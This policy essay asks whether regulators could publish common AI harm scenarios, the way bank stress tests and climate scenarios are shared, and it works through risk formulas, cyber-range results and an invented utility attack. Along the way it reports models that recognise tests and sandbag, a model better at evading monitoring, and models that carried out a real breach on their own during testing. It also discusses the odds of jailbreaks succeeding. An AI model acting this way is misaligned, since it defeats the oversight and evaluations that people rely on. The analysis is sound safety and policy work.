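The Code's flexibility has advantages, because developers know their own models best and can add a scenario without waiting for a regulator. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident shows that a model's risks may be unacceptable. OFHEO had no such routine for reviewing its stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

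### Where common scenarios could enter

When a company lists its risks, the Code requires it to take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. If the AI Office published a harm scenario, companies would therefore have to consider it, though the Code wouldn't clearly require them to test their models against it.

The AI Office may not have the staff to write a common scenario. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter said that its employees were excellent but few, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They asked the Commission to set up a foresight unit. They had assumed that the systemic risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, few enough for one office to compare in detail. But they warned that the Act's threshold, which is based on the computing power used in training, could cover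 hundreds of models within a few years.

Companies that signed the Code already meet with the AI Office in a taskforce. Its fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, covered model safety and the management of systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A group like this could agree on a few scenarios that every member would run, although members would have an interest in choosing scenarios their models handle well.

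Developers can also use *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) as a template. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and anyone may copy it. The framework is an example document for an imaginary developer and is based mainly on the Code. An earlier version offered sample wording for risk scenarios, but METR noted that developers could change it and that the Code didn't prescribe it. If many companies kept the same wording, they would have something close to a common scenario without a regulator issuing one.

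*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU rules, California's law SB 53, and the safety commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. SB 53 does give a common measure of severity by defining catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but developers still have to work out what might cause such an event. Kyrychenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 40 regulatory documents, which described the structure of risk assessments in detail but gave too little practical guidance.

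Neither review describes a supervisor that issues a common AI harm scenario for developers to test against. This is reasonable evidence that the main rules don't include one, though neither review was designed to search every country for one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, probably runs the closest thing to a common test. It tests models from different developers on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. Jackson and colleagues welcome these ranges as more realistic than ordinary benchmarks. Running different models on the same range makes them easier to compare, but a harm scenario also needs assumptions about who would attack a real company, how often they would try, and how much damage they would do.

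### Building a scenario and estimating its risk

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two tasks. Scenario building sets out the steps from a hazard, such as a model that can write malicious software, to a harm, such as a hospital losing its records. Risk estimation then assesses how likely and how harmful the scenario is. According to the paper, most existing work does the two separately. Developers often measure whatever is easy to measure, whether or not an important scenario depends on it.

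Jackson and colleagues describe one method for joining the two. Malcolm Murray and others at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, developed it in 2025. In simplified form, it estimates

**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain attack 200 times a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model increases the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8 percent, the expected harm rises to $48 million, so the model adds $28 million. In practice, experts look at how well the model does on benchmarks and estimate how much it would change each number. They give ranges, which a computer simulation combines into a range for the total harm.

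Jackson and colleagues base their list of open problems partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Henry Papadatos, also of SaferAI, contributed to both Jackson and colleagues' report and Touzet and colleagues' paper, so agreement between the two publications is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

Published scenarios tend to cover one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they don't usually follow the whole path from hazard to harm. Nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete, so estimates based on a few scenarios may be only a lower limit on the total risk. These estimates can still show which defence would help most, but they are poor evidence that a model is safe.

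Most scenarios also describe one fixed way of attacking one fixed set of defences, while real attackers and defenders keep changing what they do. Cybersecurity researchers can use a common vocabulary from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Nothing equivalent exists for CBRN attacks, manipulation or loss of control, so two groups that model the same danger may break it into different steps.

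Estimating the risk is hard because benchmarks mainly show what a model can do, and experts have to guess what that means in the real world. Few people know both AI and, say, virology well enough to do this. Some researchers use AI models to simulate experts instead. This is much cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues worry that it is circular, because the simulated experts are based on the same kind of model whose risk they are estimating.

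Estimates also depend on how the steps of an attack are related. Most current risk models assume that the steps are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has four steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If one underlying skill decides all four, it succeeds 50 percent of the time. These relationships are hard to estimate because there are so many. A risk model with 5 uncertain quantities has 10 pairs, and one with 10 has 45.

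The hardest problem is checking whether risk estimates are accurate. A bank supervisor can compare projected loan losses with actual losses in past recessions, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to prevent haven't happened. Researchers can test parts of a risk model, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers in a controlled trial. Even this will get harder as AI becomes a normal part of hacking, because there will be few AI-free attacks for comparison.

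The workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models. If models with different assumptions agree, people can have more confidence in the result, and if they disagree, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter. A common scenario would suit this approach well because several groups could estimate its risk in different ways, much as climate modellers run the same emissions through different models.

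### Who would model the risk

Touzet and colleagues suggest a system in which regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave policymakers to decide what the limits should be.

A common limit on expected harm is hard to apply when developers choose their own scenarios. Suppose the limit is $100 million a year and each kind of attack adds $30 million. A developer that models three kinds would pass with $90 million, while a more thorough one that models four would fail with $120 million. An auditor could object that the first developer left out a kind of attack, but would have a much stronger case with an agreed list of scenarios.

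Independent auditors matter whichever approach is used. The workshop participants thought that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that assembled mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed.

Some participants liked the idea of an IPCC-like body that would review risk models from many groups and publish an overall assessment, but they worried that governments and AI companies would press it to play down the risks. The IPCC stopped writing its own scenarios after 2000, so the comparison doesn't settle who would write the scenarios for AI.

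Participants didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but most wanted updates after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack. They thought a fixed calendar alone could be too slow in some periods and wasteful in others. A fixed deadline like the Federal Reserve's does avoid arguments about whether an update is needed.

### A repeatable way to write scenarios

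In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) try to make scenarios more comparable by standardising how people write them. The researchers, from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, designed a one-page worksheet covering an AI system's use, sector, users, intended outcomes, good and bad effects, and measures of success.

The researchers discussed the worksheet with 17 experts from American financial services, who described six uses of AI, including defending against cyberattacks and writing reports of suspicious transactions. The researchers then had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 expand these into 107 scenarios in three stages. It first wrote titles and short descriptions, then added users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally wrote a story and an objective for the person testing the system. Two researchers checked all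 the output at each stage.

This method standardises the form of a scenario but not its content, so two companies could fill in the same worksheet and still test for quite different things. The worksheet would at least make the difference easy to see, which the EU Code's one sentence on scenarios does not.

The method also starts from what an organisation wants to do with AI and then asks what could go wrong, whereas a threat model starts from the harm. It can therefore easily miss uses of AI that no expert thinks of. All the uses the experts described were internal to their firms, possibly because they were reluctant to discuss services for customers. One AI model wrote all 107 scenarios, which may also have introduced blind spots that reviewers find hard to notice. The researchers have drafted a list of quality checks, including questions about an attacker's skills and motives, but haven't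 formally tested it with experts.

### Futures that a model can't be tested against

Governments have also published AI scenarios that are closer to the climate pathways than to a bank stress test. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has described several ways AI might develop up to 2030. In 2023, the UK government published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and one in which it disappoints.

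These futures are useful for planning. For example, a ministry can ask whether its training schemes would cope if AI replaced many office jobs. But a developer can't test a model against a future in which AI disappoints, because that future doesn't contain steps a tester could try out, as a threat model does.

Developers could use the two kinds together. A published future might include estimates of how many people have access to powerful models and how good ordinary companies' defences are, which could serve as starting conditions for a harm scenario. If several developers took their starting conditions from the same future, they would no longer each have to guess how well defended the world will be, and their results would be easier to compare.

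### Proposals that start from bank stress tests

Kathryn Judge's history of bank stress tests is one of eight case studies from a Microsoft project that began in December 2024. Other experts wrote about fields such as civil aviation, medical devices and nuclear energy, as Judge's publisher explains.

Judge points out that banks' own tests show how well they manage risk. The EU Code resembles these tests, since the AI Office will learn a lot about how carefully each developer thinks but much less about how developers compare. In summarizing the study, Judge explains why the 2009 test worked, including the public money behind it, but does not recommend who should write scenarios for AI.

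Other proposals would test banks for failures of the AI they use. The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has warned that the financial sector is not prepared for an "AI-driven market shock", according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. The committee heard that more than 75 percent of British financial firms use AI, and concluded that supervision was lagging. John Ho, a senior lawyer at the bank Standard Chartered, said its findings put pressure on firms and regulators to treat AI stress testing as urgent. To turn the warning into a scenario, a supervisor would still have to decide which systems fail, for how long, and what happens to prices.

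Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, provide much more of the theory. They are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, and they study AI agents, which take actions such as making payments. They start from the standard formula for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share lost and the amount owed. For an agent, this becomes

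**expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach**

where reach is how much the agent can affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's payment agent has a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong on any day, can reach $2 million, and would lose half of it. The expected harm is $1,000 a day.

Suppose 100 banks use such agents. If each agent runs on a different AI model and they fail independently, one bank loses $1 million about every ten days. If all the agents share one model and fail together, all 100 banks lose $1 million each on the same day, once every nearly three years on average. The expected loss is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous for the financial system, and adding more banks with the same model doesn't spread the risk.

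Nagaraj and Lee therefore want to set limits, before something goes wrong, on how far the financial system depends on any one AI model. They warn that using different models may not be enough, because agents that rely more on each other's outputs under stress can still fail together. Because nobody can list in advance every harmful thing an agent might do, they also favour reverse stress tests, which might start from a failure of the payment system.

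They don't think banks can deal with this risk by holding more capital, because capital can cover a financial loss but can't undo an irreversible action, such as leaking customers' private data. They conclude that banks need to prevent such harms, for example by never giving the agent access to the data, and can't rely on detecting them afterwards.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action in time. This is plausible for an agent that acts within milliseconds, but it would be false for a bank that held every large payment for an hour while a person checked it. Nagaraj and Lee also say that their numbers are only illustrative and that estimating real ones is the main unsolved problem. Supervisors can use their work to decide what kind of failure to put in a scenario, but not yet how severe to make it.

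Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, do estimate a size for one danger, which is that many investors trade on similar AI predictions. They use the shareholdings that nearly 11,000 investment managers reported to American regulators between 2013 and 2024. In their model, extreme losses grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − r)

where r is larger when more investors use AI, when their predictions are more alike, and when those predictions have more influence on the prices they are meant to forecast. They estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. A shock that would have cost investors 10 percent would cost them between about 12 and 15 percent.

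A supervisor could add an increase like this to an ordinary market shock to create a simple AI scenario that applies to every bank. But Meng and Chen acknowledge that they can't directly show how much AI predictions cause prices to move, and their data are quarterly and include few crises. The top of their range is three times the bottom, so a supervisor would have to choose the severity largely by judgement.

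## Which features of the template carry over to AI harm

Suppose a public body wrote a handful of AI harm scenarios and had every large developer test its models against them. The case for doing this rests on six premises. Banks and climate researchers have already shown that some of them can hold:

| Premise | Precedent in bank scenarios | Precedent in climate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variables can describe the harm | Yes, 28 economic variables | Yes, emissions, forcing and temperature |
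| The publisher can calibrate severity | Yes, against past recessions | Partly, from limits on plausible emissions, without probabilities |
| A model links the scenario to a result for each institution | Yes, fitted to past loan losses | Partly, through a long and little-tested chain |
| Revision keeps pace with events | Yes, every year | Not reliably, since some sets have lasted a decade |
| Publication doesn't spoil the test | Disputed | Mostly untested, since few users face consequences |
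| Someone can act on a bad result | Yes, through capital requirements | Rarely |

### Variables that every developer can share

The Federal Reserve can test 32 banks against the same hypothetical recession because the assumed 30 percent fall in house prices doesn't depend on which bank is being tested. A scenario about criminals misusing AI can likewise fix the attackers' skill, money and time, the target's defences, the number of attempts each year and the damage from each successful attack. None of these depends on whose AI model the attackers use.

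A shared scenario works less well for loss of control, where an AI system causes harm that nobody asked it to cause. The system's own tendencies matter most, and the scenario can't specify those because the test is meant to measure them. It can still specify the situation, such as the system's task, the accounts it can use and how closely people watch it.

Some harms also cross the usual categories. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of a cyberattack that compromises safety procedures in a biological laboratory. A set of scenarios that covers cyberattacks and biological weapons separately could miss such an attack.

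Units are easier for banks because all their losses are in money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a lost dollar and a broken rule, so they keep such harms separate. However, the UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues describe, scores pandemics and cyberattacks on the same scales of impact and likelihood, which is good enough for a rough ranking. A scenario about a single harm can avoid the problem by reporting that harm in its own unit, such as days without power.

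### An invented attack on a utility

In this example, which is entirely invented, a small criminal group tries to cut off a regional utility's supply for two days. The attack has four stages, and the group has to complete all of them. The published scenario supplies most of the inputs:

| Input | Who supplies it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The group's skill, budget and time | Scenario | Moderate skill, $50,000, six weeks |
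| The utility's defences | Scenario | Good |
| Attempts per year | Scenario | 10 |
| Damage from each success | Scenario | $50 million |
| Chance of success without AI | Scenario | 3% |
| Success at each stage with the AI model's help | Developer | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 |

If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18

Ten attempts a year would then cause $90 million in expected damage, compared with $15 million without AI, so the developer's model adds $75 million.

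The publisher could also include a harsher setting in which the utility has poor defences and the group would succeed 10 percent of the time without AI. The developer repeats its measurements and gets success probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the stages, which multiply to about 0.48. Expected damage rises to about $239 million, of which the model adds $189 million. The whole attack is more than two and a half times as likely to succeed as in the milder setting, although no single stage is twice as likely to succeed.

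The division of labour resembles the American bank test, where the scenario sets the unemployment rate and the bank provides data on its loans. But the Federal Reserve runs the loss models itself, while here each developer measures its own success rates. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. Publishing only the four success rates would be like a bank reporting its borrowers' credit scores as losses.

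Safeguards are another input that developers measure for themselves. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 percent of the disallowed requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping, compared with 59 percent for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The protection this gives depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker with 20 attempts would get through at least once about 83 percent of the time. Blocking the attacker's account after three refusals would reduce that to about 23 percent. A common scenario would have to specify how many accounts attackers can open, or two developers with the same refusal rate could report very different risks.

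### How a shared assumption could mislead everyone

Multiplying the four rates gives an exact result if the developer measures each stage using only the runs that completed the earlier ones. If the developer instead tests each stage separately, starting every tester from a position where the earlier stages are already complete, the product is correct only if success at one stage is statistically independent of success at the next.

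That is unlikely, because some groups will be better than others at using the model. In the extreme case, the same half of the groups would succeed at both of the hardest stages and at everything before them, so the attack would succeed 50 percent of the time instead of 18. In the harsher setting, the figure would be 70 percent instead of 48. The mistake is therefore proportionally larger in the milder setting, where the result looks most reassuring.

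Suppose a second developer's model has a success rate of 0.65 at every stage. Multiplying the rates gives 0.18 again, so the two models look equally dangerous. But if success is perfectly correlated across stages, the overall success rate is 0.5 for the first model and 0.65 for the second. Assuming the stages are independent can therefore hide a difference between the developers' models as well as understate the risk of both.

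If every developer wrote its own scenario, probably only some would make this mistake. A common scenario with an instruction to multiply would spread the mistake to all of them, much as every user of the NGFS's 2024 loss figures inherited an error from a retracted paper. Regulators might then take the developers' similar results as confirmation.

Nagaraj and Lee describe the same problem in AI agents that take actions for a bank. A single successful attack can make harmful actions more likely, delay their detection and widen what the agent can reach. In their illustrative simulation, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of separate estimates of these factors. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which diagram how each event changes the probability of others. These networks can represent the links between stages, but they need many estimates that experts find hard to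 give. The simplest remedy is to run the attack from start to finish and count how often it succeeds.

### Calibrating severity on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already runs whole attacks on simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", is small and weakly defended. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model finished 16 steps on average.

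A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the attack on the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to beat a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI had already warned in April that networks without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. It spent five months building a much harder one, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had beaten it:

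| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network to hold much longer.

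*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences for technical reasons. The network was also small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual today. The goal was narrow, and a configuration error let the models reach protected systems without breaking through the outer ones first.

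The configuration error matters more when the skipped stage would have been harder. In the utility example, skipping the first stage would raise the chance of success only from 0.18 to 0.20. If the first stage were as hard as the last, skipping it would double the chance.

Other conditions made the test harder for the models, which had no human help. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that these models can break into a well-secured network unaided, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed against a real utility whose staff are watching for attacks.

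Another drawback for calibration is that the success rate rose from zero to 100 percent in one generation of models, so it doesn't distinguish the new models from each other. A bank scenario so severe that every bank failed would have the same weakness. Time and cost still distinguish the new models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's were well under half of GPT-6 Astra's.

Nagaraj and Lee rank scenarios by how much an attack would cost the attacker, and their reason is theoretical. Bank scenario designers ask how improbable a recession is, but an attack on a computer network happens because someone chooses it. A publisher could define a "severe but plausible" attack as one that costs less than, say, $10,000, then revise the scenario as prices fall. The $168 covers only the use of the model, though. A real criminal would also have to get a model without safeguards and might go to prison.

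The choice of scenario also changes the result, as tests by the security company Irregular show. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the share of challenges that two models solved at each level of difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges alone would show no change, while the Easy ones alone would show a more than fourfold improvement. The labels are also a poor guide to difficulty for AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A publisher would need to measure severity by running several models through a draft scenario, because experts may misjudge what is hard for AI models.

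The bank precedent applies in part. AISI can rank Zero Energy as harder than The Last Ones, and results from older models support this, but the ranking measures only difficulty for the attacker. Estimating the severity of the harm, such as how long a city would be without power, requires separate evidence from real outages.

### Whether an annual review is enough

The Federal Reserve revises its scenario once a year, which now seems too infrequent for cyberattacks. A scenario published in January 2026 could reasonably have treated The Last Ones as a network that no AI model could take over on its own. A model took it over in April, and by December two models were reliably beating a far better defended network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for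 all organisations". The NCSC also considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

AISI tracks the pace with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of

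2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

in a year. A scenario that assumed models could manage ten-hour tasks would face models that manage 59-hour tasks at its next annual review. Only three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months, which implies a factor of 2.8. Newer models have since beaten the February projection as well. A publisher that timed its reviews by a forecast of progress would probably have been late both times.

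Construction time makes this worse. Zero Energy took five months to build, slightly longer than the estimated doubling time, so a network that is hard enough for the models available when work begins may be too easy by the time it opens. Designers would have to design for models at least one doubling ahead and accept that every model might fail at first.

A fixed annual date is still useful, but some events should trigger an earlier review:

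| Event | What may need revising | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model beats the hardest test in most runs | The defences in the scenario | Zero Energy |
| A developer can't rule out its own highest danger level | The success rates a publisher expects | OpenAI's assessment of Astra |
| A freely downloadable model matches the best restricted ones | The number and skill of attackers | Not yet, but the gap has narrowed |
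| A serious incident follows a route the scenario omits | The stages, or who starts the attack | The Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI sets its "Critical" cyber level partly by whether a model can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this capability and scaled up its testing of safeguards. Such an announcement can come months before outsiders finish their tests, so it makes a good early trigger. But the developer decides when to make it, so it shouldn't be the only trigger.

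Downloadable models matter because criminals can remove their safeguards. In AISI's cyber tests, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025. The gap was narrower in later tests, which covered progress up to February 2026, but AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match more recent advances. If the gap were six months, a scenario that gave criminals last year's technology would already be out of date.

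The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the kind of incident that could change a scenario's basic story. OpenAI's models carried it out on their own during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Scenarios that always began with a criminal would not have covered it. Axios also reports that some testers are getting far less time to study models before release, which makes it harder to add reviews.

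An early review could keep the scenario's story and update only the attackers' costs or the target's defences. Testers could then run one older model on both versions to preserve the comparison with earlier results. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs would come to about $2,000, a small expense next to the five months of construction.

### Training to the test

Banks could exploit a published scenario by arranging their balance sheets around it, and AI developers could exploit one by training their models on it. If the scenario included the exact requests that testers would make, a developer could train its model to refuse those requests but still answer similar ones, which would improve its test result more than its safety.

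Some training in response to a scenario is desirable, such as when developers read that attacks on utilities are a concern and train their models to refuse to help with any such attack. It becomes a problem when developers know more about the test than they could learn from an attacker's behaviour. Similarly, a bank can respond to a stress test by making fewer risky loans or by making loans that only look safe in the stress-test model.

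In the 2026 bank test, the Federal Reserve applied its market shock to positions that banks had held a week before it published the draft. An AI regulator could use the same timing by having developers submit a fixed version of a model before they learn which variant of the scenario it will face. Each later version would need a new test, which could become expensive because developers update their models often.

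### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a stress test. It might avoid a harmful action that it would take in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. A stress test does not change how a bank's loans perform. Nagaraj and Lee find no analogue for this problem in banking, and climate scenarios have none either.

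If some models recognise tests more often than others, a common scenario could rank them in the wrong order, which would defeat its purpose of comparing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer's model would take a harmful action in 10 percent of real cases, but recognises 80 percent of tests and never takes the action in those. Testers would observe a rate of 2 percent. Another developer's model would take the action in 4 percent of real cases and also avoids it in tests it recognises, but it recognises only 25 percent of them. Testers would observe a rate of 3 percent, so the more dangerous model would get the better result.

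High scores on dangerous capabilities are fairly reliable even when a model recognizes that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra can't have broken into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 just because it knew it was in a test. A low score is weaker evidence, since a model could fail on purpose. Test recognition is therefore a bigger problem for loss-of-control scenarios than for misuse scenarios, because the reassuring result in a loss-of-control scenario is usually that the model did nothing wrong.

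Models may recognize a published scenario more easily, because they can learn its text during training. Unpublished variants should reduce this risk, but a model could still detect that the setting is artificial, for example if a simulated company lacks real users or years of accumulated clutter.

Testers can look for signs of recognition by monitoring what a model writes and does, but this may be getting harder. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra performed better than its predecessors but was also better at avoiding monitoring. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI has since interviewed 25 experts about how well oversight, including audits before release, will hold up as models improve.

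### Detail that would help an attacker

An AI harm scenario could help someone cause the harm it describes if it detailed how to shut down a utility, or which steps in making a pathogen an AI model handles best. Finance and climate research haven't had to deal with this problem. Nobody can use the Federal Reserve's scenario to cause a recession, for example. AI scenarios therefore can't simply be as open as those in finance and climate research.

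The danger of publishing a scenario depends on its subject. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has found that the recent AI-assisted attacks exploit no new weaknesses, so a scenario that described them in general terms would tell criminals little. Biological scenarios need much more secrecy, because a useful detail could remain dangerous for decades.

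A publisher could release an outline and keep the variants confidential:

| Public | Confidential |
|---|---|
| The kind of attacker, with budget and time | The exact systems in the test |
| The kind of target and how well it is defended | Their weaknesses |
| The stages in general terms | The tasks and requests that testers use |
| How testers measure success and harm | Records of what the models did |
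| Each developer's overall result | Results that would show attackers where to start |

Mengesha proposes a similar system for emergency planning. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for how they would respond to each one. The library could be widely available while the plans stayed restricted. An independent panel with changing members would choose the scenarios, which should make it harder for any one company to influence the choice.

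Confidential variants have to be equally hard, or a developer could do well by luck. Every developer could face the same five variants, or testers could run one older model through every variant and discard any that gave unusual results. The variants also need independent reviewers. Outsiders found gaps in the Federal Reserve's draft scenario by trying to reproduce it, which they couldn't do with a secret test. A few researchers with security clearance could check the variants, though they would catch fewer mistakes than the public.

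Secrecy could also make neglect like OFHEO's harder to notice.

### Who could act on a bad result

The Federal Reserve turns a bank's stress test result into one number, its stress capital buffer. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI has no equivalent. Capital can't undo irreversible harm, and protections against harmful AI actions aren't interchangeable, whereas a dollar of capital can absorb any kind of loss. For example, extra staff to review an agent's actions can't replace the ability to undo a payment. A regulator could therefore accept any of several combinations of protections, such as strict limits on who may use the model, or wider access with stronger safeguards and monitoring.

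At present the developer mostly decides, even under the EU Code. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which it had set itself.

Outsiders can also reduce the risk, which has no close parallel in bank tests. If an AI model makes the attack in the example more likely to succeed, the utility can improve its defences. NCSC appealed to organisations on the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, which shows how a test of AI models can lead to advice for potential victims of attacks. A common scenario could include its assumptions about defences, so that a utility could compare them with its own.

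US supervisors could run a rigorous bank stress test in 2009 partly because public money was available to banks that fell short. An AI regulator that couldn't delay a release or help utilities prepare would have good reason to avoid alarming results, particularly if publishing them would show criminals which model to use. A regulator would therefore need the authority to restrict a model and a way to warn likely targets privately before the results were published.

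Shared limits might also help developers act together. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to invest jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Agreeing on a scenario and a limit would at least reduce that uncertainty, although players in a laboratory have far less to gain by defecting than companies racing to release products.

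### The case that the comparison fails

One objection to the comparison with banks is that AI has no loss history to check a scenario against, so both the scenario's severity and the final estimate of harm depend heavily on judgement.

The best reply is that climate scenarios are useful even though they also lack a record of the futures they describe. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 3°C of warming, yet researchers and central banks use shared scenarios for it to compare models and find out which assumptions matter. They can do this without knowing whether any of the scenarios will happen. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem. As Jackson and colleagues recount, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking it down into smaller failures that engineers could observe.

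Some parts of an AI scenario have a historical record. A suspected state-linked cyberattack disabled a British power facility for days in 2026 (Jones, *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack*, August 2026). Whether or not the attackers used AI, such an outage provides evidence of how long repairs take and what they cost. The NCSC also reports what it calls a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, so a record of common attacks is beginning to form.

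But this reply has limits. Climate modellers can rely on physics to estimate warming from emissions, but estimating economic loss from warming is their least reliable step, and most of an AI scenario resembles that step. The nuclear method also requires engineers to list the ways a reactor can fail, and Jackson and colleagues say nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems. The climate precedent therefore supports using shared scenarios to compare developers and find weaknesses. It gives much less support to a legal limit on expected harm, since supervisors have mostly avoided basing capital requirements on climate results.

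Climate scenarios don't solve the problem of adversaries who adapt. A recession doesn't change course because banks have prepared for it, but attackers change their methods in response to defenses. Suppose the published attack on a utility succeeds 18 percent of the time, and a different attack succeeds 15 percent of the time. Developers and utilities defend against the published attack and cut its success rate to 9 percent. The test result has halved, but attackers switch to the other attack, so their actual success rate falls only to 15 percent.

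AISI's design for Zero Energy suggests a partial remedy. AISI gave the models a goal but no route, and they found ways in that AISI had not planned. A common scenario could do the same by specifying the attacker, the target and the harm while leaving the steps open. Testers would then measure the best route the model could find, although human attackers might still find a better one.

The remaining objection is that AI harm falls on people outside the company that developed the model. A bank's losses reduce its own capital, so its shareholders suffer first. But a developer whose model helps shut down a power utility may lose nothing, while the utility's customers lose electricity. Nagaraj and Lee find a related result in their model of cyberattacks, in which firms spend too little on prevention because others get part of the benefit.

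Bank failures also hurt outsiders, and governments introduced stress tests largely for that reason. The objection is therefore a better argument for making an AI test compulsory than for not having one. It does rule out copying the banks' pass mark, because the CET1 ratio shows whether a bank would survive, and a developer could easily survive a year in which its model helped to black out ten towns. An AI pass mark would have to limit the harm done to the towns, and the developer shouldn't choose it.
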